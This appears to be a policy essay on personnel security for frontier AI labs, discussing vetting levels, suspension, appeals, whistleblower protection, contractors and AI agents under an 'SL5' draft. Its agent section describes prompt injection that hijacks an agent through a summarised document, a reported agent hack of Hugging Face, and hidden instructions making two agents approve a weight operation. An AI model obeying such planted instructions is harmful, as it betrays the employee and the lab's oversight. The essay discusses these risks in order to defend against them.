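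*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access after the alleged bugging of OpenAI's conference room. A smaller top level would also fit that advice.

### Provisional access and suspension

The draft allows provisional access if the company adds compensating controls. There should be no provisional access, as at nuclear plants, for SenL-5 or for administrators who can change other people's permissions. Other recruits could start on older models and ordinary code, using an account that expires after 60 days. Without an expiry date, a recruit whose check gets stuck could keep provisional access for years.

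Slow screening also means more people have provisional access at once. If the company hires 1,000 people a year and screening takes eight weeks, about 150 people will have provisional access at any time. If screening takes two weeks, the number falls to about 40.

Once someone has full access, the company needs a quick way to suspend it and a slower, fairer way to revoke it. An officer on duty should be able to suspend a person immediately on reasonable suspicion. Within ten working days, someone else should have to review the evidence and either extend or end the suspension. Only an adjudicator should be able to revoke access, and only after the employee has had a chance to respond. Officers will act sooner if a mistaken suspension means a week off work on full pay for the employee rather than the end of their career.

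Suspending a custodian takes preparation. The draft suggests splitting cryptographic keys among several custodians so that no one person can unlock the weights. A custodian who leaves still knows part of the secret, so the company must replace the secret. The company also needs enough custodians to keep working when one is suspended, or managers will hesitate to suspend anyone.

### Appeals and conditional waivers

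The port workers' programme refused more than 13,000 people who never answered a letter. An AI company should not let this happen, because it can reach its employees directly. It should speak to each employee facing refusal, give them written reasons and help them obtain missing documents. The employee should keep full pay and do less sensitive work until the appeal ends.

The person who hears the appeal should not report to the head of security or to the employee's manager. An arbitrator chosen jointly by the company and staff representatives would be suitable, and the industry body could supply cleared arbitrators for cases with secret evidence. The arbitrator should be able to restore access at SenL-1 to SenL-4, but at SenL-5 should only be able to order a fresh decision by a different official, because nobody can recover weights once a thief has copied them.

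This compromise is hard on a custodian who wins an appeal and is then refused again. The company should offer comparable work, but a researcher kept away from the newest models may fall behind in her career even if her pay doesn't change. That is another reason to put few jobs at SenL-5.

A waiver fits cases where the worrying fact is true but manageable. Suppose a SenL-4 engineer owes $60,000 after a divorce and has missed several payments. The company could let her keep her access for a year if she shows proof of repayment every quarter and doesn't approve any operation on the weights. The limit on approvals protects the company even if she stops repaying, whereas a promise to be careful would add almost no protection.

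The conditions a company sets should also be ones that staff can meet. Telling a researcher to stop calling his parents in Shanghai would be cruel, and his colleagues would learn to conceal their own family ties. The company could instead ask him to report any official who contacts his parents about his work, and promise to help if that happens.

### Staff who report safety concerns

An employee who thinks a model is unsafe may argue with managers, read documents outside her own project and contact a regulator. A disloyal employee might do the same. The US government guidance reproduced in the SL5 draft says that some insider crimes follow "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues, and recommends that security teams use personnel records to find such patterns. A company that applied this advice carelessly could put conscientious critics on a watchlist.

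Some of those critics may be protecting the company from spies. Years before the alleged bugging, OpenAI employees raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. An insider-threat team reporting to those leaders could have treated the complaints as a sign of disloyalty.

The company should keep employees' safety reports out of screening files and send them to people who have no part in access decisions. If the security team wants to suspend or revoke someone's access within a year of that person filing a safety report, an outside reviewer should first confirm that the evidence would justify the same action against a colleague who had never filed one. In an emergency, the team could act first and have the review done within two days.

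A spy could file a safety report to make himself harder to remove. The outside review limits this risk, because evidence that he copied files would still be enough to suspend him. The company should write its agreements, including the restrictions that apply to SenL-5 staff after they leave, so that they never stop anyone from reporting a danger to a regulator. The company can still require people to use a secure channel and to leave out weights and code that the regulator doesn't need.

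### Contractors

The draft also assigns sensitivity levels to outside developers, and each supplier is expected to pass security requirements on to its subcontractors. The AI company should confirm each contractor's identity itself instead of trusting an agency's list. Its contracts should require the agency to report departures and job changes the same day. A replacement engineer needs screening at the right level before taking over.

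Every vendor in a Red Zone also needs a SenL-5 escort. If 20 contractors a day each need an escort for four hours, escorting them takes the full working day of ten custodians. A zone that operates around the clock also needs two authorised people present for all 168 hours of the week, which takes at least nine people working 40 hours each. A company with 65 custodians and several sites could run short of them.

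It could reduce the need for escorts by grouping repairs into planned visits or clearing a few regular technicians to SenL-5. It should not give custodians' badges to ordinary guards to save time. If it needs far more escorts than expected, the site has too many visitors or the Red Zone is too large.

### AI agents that use an employee's access

AI agents can read files, run code and send messages on an employee's behalf. Checks on criminal records and foreign relatives don't apply to an agent, and screening its user doesn't make it safe. An attacker could hide an instruction in a document that a loyal engineer asks her agent to summarise, and the agent might follow it. According to Mint, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, another technology company.

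The SL5 draft counts misaligned or compromised AI models as a kind of insider threat but contains no measures specifically against them. It expects many defences against spies to help and plans more specific ones for later versions. It does confine experiments that models write and run to restricted environments outside the Weight Enclaves. The experts in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked rules for what AI agents may access third in priority, well ahead of staff vetting.

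Many of the rules for AI agents follow from the ones for people. Each agent should have its own identity, so that its actions are logged separately from the employee's. It should have only the access its task requires, and never more than its user has. When the company suspends an employee, it should stop all of that person's agents in the same step. A company with 5,000 staff running ten agents each would have 50,000 agent identities to track, so this must happen automatically.

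An AI agent should never count as one of the two people who must approve an operation on the weights. If it did, a dishonest engineer could approve her own request through her agent. Two agents controlled by different engineers would add little protection if they ran on the same model, since one hidden instruction might cause both to approve a harmful request.

When something goes wrong, the employee should answer for her instructions and any permission she knowingly added, and the company for the model's unexpected behaviour and any permissions it set too broadly. Employees would have a reason to hide accidents if they were responsible for everything, but without any responsibility, a thief could tell an agent to copy the files and then blame a malfunction. The company therefore needs a record that neither employees nor their agents can alter, showing what instructions employees gave.

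### Figures worth publishing

A useful annual report on the programme would include:

- the number of employees and contractors at each level, and how many people can copy the weights without a second person's approval (ideally none)
- the share of rescreens that are overdue, and the typical and longest waits for a decision
- the number of people on provisional access, and how long the slowest tenth have been waiting
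- the number of flags, suspensions, refusals, waivers and appeals, and how many appeals succeeded
- refusal rates for citizens and non-citizens, where the groups are large enough to protect privacy
- the number of government recommendations against a person, and how often the company followed them
- the number of access reviews that began within a year of a safety report
- the share of old accounts, keys and AI agents that still worked an hour after somebody lost access

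The report should leave out custodians' names, the thresholds that trigger alerts and the questions investigators use to check a person's account of their past. A rival could learn something from the exact number of people at the top level, so the company might give a range.

Some of these numbers are easy to misread. If appeals rarely succeed, the company may be deciding well, or its reviewers may be too deferential. An outside auditor should examine a sample of cases and try to log in to some closed accounts. Gekker and colleagues suggest that a joint board of government and industry could oversee independent audits of security partnerships, so that neither side dominates. For staff vetting, employees should also have seats on the board, since a wrong refusal harms them.
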